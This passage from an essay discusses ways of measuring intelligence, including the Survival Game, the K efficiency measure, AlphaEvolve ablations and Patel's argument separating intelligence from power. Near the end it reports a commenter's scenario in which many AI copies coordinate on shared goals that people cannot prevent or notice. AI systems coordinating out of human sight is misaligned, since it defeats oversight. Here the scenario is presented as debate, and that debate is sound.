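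*Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (Zhan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) models its intelligence test, the "Survival Game", on natural selection. The paper imagines members of a species queuing to enter a room, where each must answer a question. Those who answer wrongly vanish, and the species passes if anyone answers correctly. The test measures intelligence by the number of failures before the first success, and a lower and more consistent number means greater intelligence.

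Counting the failures before a success distinguishes a good method from a large number of attempts. Suppose a species survives if at least one member guesses the correct answer out of 1,000 possibilities. A species with 10,000 members who guess at random has more than a 99.99% chance of survival, and so does a species with 100 members who can rule out all but ten answers before guessing. But the random guessers fail 999 times on average before a success, while the others fail only nine times.

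Zhan and colleagues define three levels by how quickly long runs of failures become rare. They compare the probability of exactly $x$ failures with a power law, $x^{-\alpha}$:

- If $\alpha$ is 2 or less, the average number of failures is infinite, and the system is at the "Limited" level.
- If $\alpha$ is above 2 but no more than 3, the average is finite but the variance is infinite, and the system is "Capable".
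- If $\alpha$ is above 3, both are finite, and the system is "Autonomous".

On two image-search tasks, the best models tested had an $\alpha$ of about 1.7 or lower. Runs of more than 1,000 failures are a fifth as common as runs of more than 100 when $\alpha$ is 1.7, and would be about 1/300 as common if it were 3.5.

Most AI systems tested in the Survival Game reached only the Limited level on complex tasks. Assuming that the trend among models of the time would continue, the researchers projected that a language model would need $10^{26}$ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to become Autonomous on general tasks, and that suitable hardware was 70 years away. Astra solved problem 126 in all four attempts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is little better than enumeration at difficult mathematics. But its average over all 68 problems is unknown, because the Survival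 Game requires a system to keep trying until it succeeds, and Astra has not yet solved most of them.

Selection's level would depend on the landscape. On the smooth 20-site landscape, the parent-and-child method fails far less often than a blind search. If only the all-ones genome has an advantage, the method does slightly worse than a blind search, so it belongs at the Limited level.

The tail of the distribution isn't enough to settle this. On any single task, a blind sampler has the same small chance of success at every try, so the average and variance of its failure count are finite, and the power-law test alone would classify it as Autonomous. Zhan and colleagues avoid this by treating a failure count close to that of an exhaustive search as infinite. This convention is sensible, but someone has to decide what counts as close.

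The queue picture of natural selection also leaves out heredity. Each individual in the queue gives one answer that is either right or wrong, and nobody learns from earlier attempts. In a real population, the offspring of partly successful organisms inherit the traits that worked. The queue is therefore less like selection than like blind sampling, or at best like a species whose members already know something about the answer.

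### Comparing the cost with that of a blind search

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, measure intelligence by how much cheaper a search is than a blind one:

$$K = \log_{10}\frac{\tau_{\text{blind}}}{\tau_{\text{agent}}}$$

Here $\tau_{\text{agent}}$ is the average number of steps the agent takes to reach its goal, and $\tau_{\text{blind}}$ is the average number for a random walk through the same possibilities. Both can also be measured in physical units such as energy. A $K$ of 0 means the agent does no better than chance, and each additional point means its search is ten times as efficient. They apply this to an amoeba moving towards a chemical and a flatworm regrowing its head, and estimate that such organisms are between 200 and a sextillion ($10^{21}$) times as efficient as a random walk, or a $K$ of about 2 to 21.

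In the 20-site example, the corresponding random walk keeps every child, whatever its fitness. It takes about 1.6 million tries on average, while the parent-and-child method takes 130, so selection has a $K$ of about 4.1. If only the all-ones genome has an advantage, $K$ is exactly 0, because selection is then a random walk until it reaches that genome.

One fault in dividing optimization power by resources is that a blind sampler looks less intelligent the longer it runs. $K$ fixes this by in effect subtracting the logarithm of the resources instead, so a blind sampler scores about zero however long it runs.

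But $K$ shares another fault with optimization power. If the smooth landscape had 100 sites instead of 20, a blind search would need about $10^{30}$ tries and the parent-and-child method only about 1,070, which gives a $K$ of about 27. By this measure, a few lines of code that copy a string and keep the better version are more intelligent than a flatworm. The solver who knows that the sites are independent needs 101 tries and gets a $K$ of about 28, so her large advantage in speed over selection barely shows in the score.

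Chis-Ciure and Levin say that $K$ must always refer to a particular set of possibilities, and that it "is only as good as the null model". Their measure is therefore useful for comparing two searchers on the same problem. The 100-site example counts against their stronger claim that the measure adjusts automatically for task difficulty and so can put amoebas, flatworms and brains on the same scale.

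### Where AlphaEvolve's intelligence lies

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines a selection loop with a language model. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) explains that it keeps a population of computer programs, uses language models to propose changes, scores the results and bases further changes on the best programs. The language models aren't trained on the problem. The computer scientist Ernest Davis notes that AlphaEvolve's predecessor FunSearch, which had the same basic design, succeeded on only four mathematical problems, while AlphaEvolve succeeded on thirteen, as well as several practical ones.

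Natural selection gets its variants from copying errors, but AlphaEvolve gets them from a model that has learned from a great deal of human writing and code. So AlphaEvolve's success may not show that selection is intelligent, even if selection works much the same way in both. FunSearch used millions of samples from small models, while AlphaEvolve can work with thousands from stronger ones.

Researchers can separate the contribution of the evolutionary loop from that of the models proposing changes by using ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time. Graphcore Research's *AlphaEvolve* summarises DeepMind's ablations, which show that both matter. Performance fell significantly when researchers removed the loop and asked the models to improve the original program each time. It also fell when they used only small models or removed useful context from the prompts.

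*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compared 50 AlphaEvolve runs that used a cheap model with 20 that used a more capable, more expensive one. The more capable model tended to make better suggestions and often reached better scores in fewer steps. Running more searches in parallel also led to good results sooner, but at a higher total cost. Similarly, a larger population needs fewer generations but more organisms.

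*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) reports quantitative results for a similar loop in which the model does research before suggesting changes.

| Task | Starting score | Best without research | Best with research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | 0.389 | 2.735 | 2.981 |
| Molecular prediction | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.815 |

Research accounted for about a tenth of the total improvement in circle packing and three-quarters in molecular prediction. Since the loop was present throughout, these numbers measure the value of better variation but not of selection.

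Measuring the value of selection requires running the same model without the evolutionary loop. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, does this by testing a version that repeatedly gives the model the same starting solution. In other tests, versions that showed the model two or three other solutions beat AlphaEvolve's result, while versions that developed each solution only from its own ancestors did not. This resembles the advantage of recombination, except that here the model chooses what to combine.

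Changes to the search loop don't always matter. *The Little Scientist* (2026) tested several designs for evolutionary search with language models, including some that kept records of hypotheses and plans. The best result from every controlled variant fell between 0.857 and 0.877 on its benchmark. Either the same thing limited all the designs, or the task left little room for improvement.

How much selection adds depends on the proposer, the process that generates candidates. Suppose a 20-site genome starts with ten ones, and every child is a randomly mutated copy of that original. A child with all 20 ones would appear about once in 17 trillion tries. With selection, it takes about 130 tries. Selection would add nothing if the proposer produced the right genome on its first try.

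AlphaEvolve lies between these cases. Like natural selection, it tests variants and builds on those that work, but much of its efficiency comes from the model. People also choose the problem and write the scoring function. Kazakçı argued in *Conceptive Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that genetic algorithms only construct objects and don't conceive of new kinds. In AlphaEvolve, conceiving of new kinds still falls largely to the model and the people who use the system. Its results are therefore poor evidence that selection alone is intelligent.

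### Power without intelligence

Measures that adjust for the resources used are useful for judging intelligence, but raw power is still worth measuring. Epoch AI published the results of its expensive attempts because a solution to one of these problems is interesting however someone obtained it. What a system can do for $220,000 matters if a company can afford to spend that much, even if most of the money goes on failed attempts.

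Optimization power also differs from the size of a system's effects. Early photosynthetic bacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which changed nearly everything that lived afterwards. The oxygen was a by-product of how they fed, and selection did not favour them for producing it. A score for optimization power can therefore leave out a population's most important effect.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that people often confuse intelligence with power when they think about AI. If intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals in many domains, he says, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel thinks political power comes mainly from authority and trust, which lead large numbers of people to cooperate. Physicists don't run the world, and Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine,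 died in poverty. But Britain had many people like Trevithick, and they helped make the country powerful.

Patel concludes that training AI systems to be good at tasks such as coding does not necessarily make any one of them powerful. He expects automated companies to outcompete others in ordinary commercial ways and does not expect a single AI to outthink everyone, though he accepts that an AI could seek power.

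The Stalin example is less damaging to Legg and Hutter's definition than it looks, because their formula adds up what an agent would achieve across all environments, not what it has achieved in its actual one. To score Stalin, we would have to place him in many other situations, most of which would have no party or secret police, and see how well he did. The example does count against inferring intelligence directly from what a person or machine has accomplished. Stalin's results depended on the work of millions of people, who can be counted either as resources he used or as part of the system being measured.

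A commenter on Patel's essay objected that AI systems could overcome the limits of individual people. A physicist may know little about politics, and a politician may not understand what physics makes possible, but one AI could understand both. Thousands of nearly identical copies of it could pursue shared goals in ways that people might be unable to prevent or even notice. The commenter accepts Patel's point that power depends on cooperation, but disputes that AI would find it as hard as people do. This argument depends on the copies keeping the same goals and coordinating well, which is a separate question from how intelligent each one is.

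Patel's explanation of power also fits rulers better than it fits natural selection. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics through large numbers, rapid reproduction and the survival of those the drug fails to kill, without authority, trust or abstract thought. A resistant infection is just as dangerous to a hospital even if the bacteria needed trillions of failures to become resistant. Similarly, someone assessing whether an AI system could break into a power company's network should measure what it achieves with the largest budget an attacker could afford, and report its efficiency separately.
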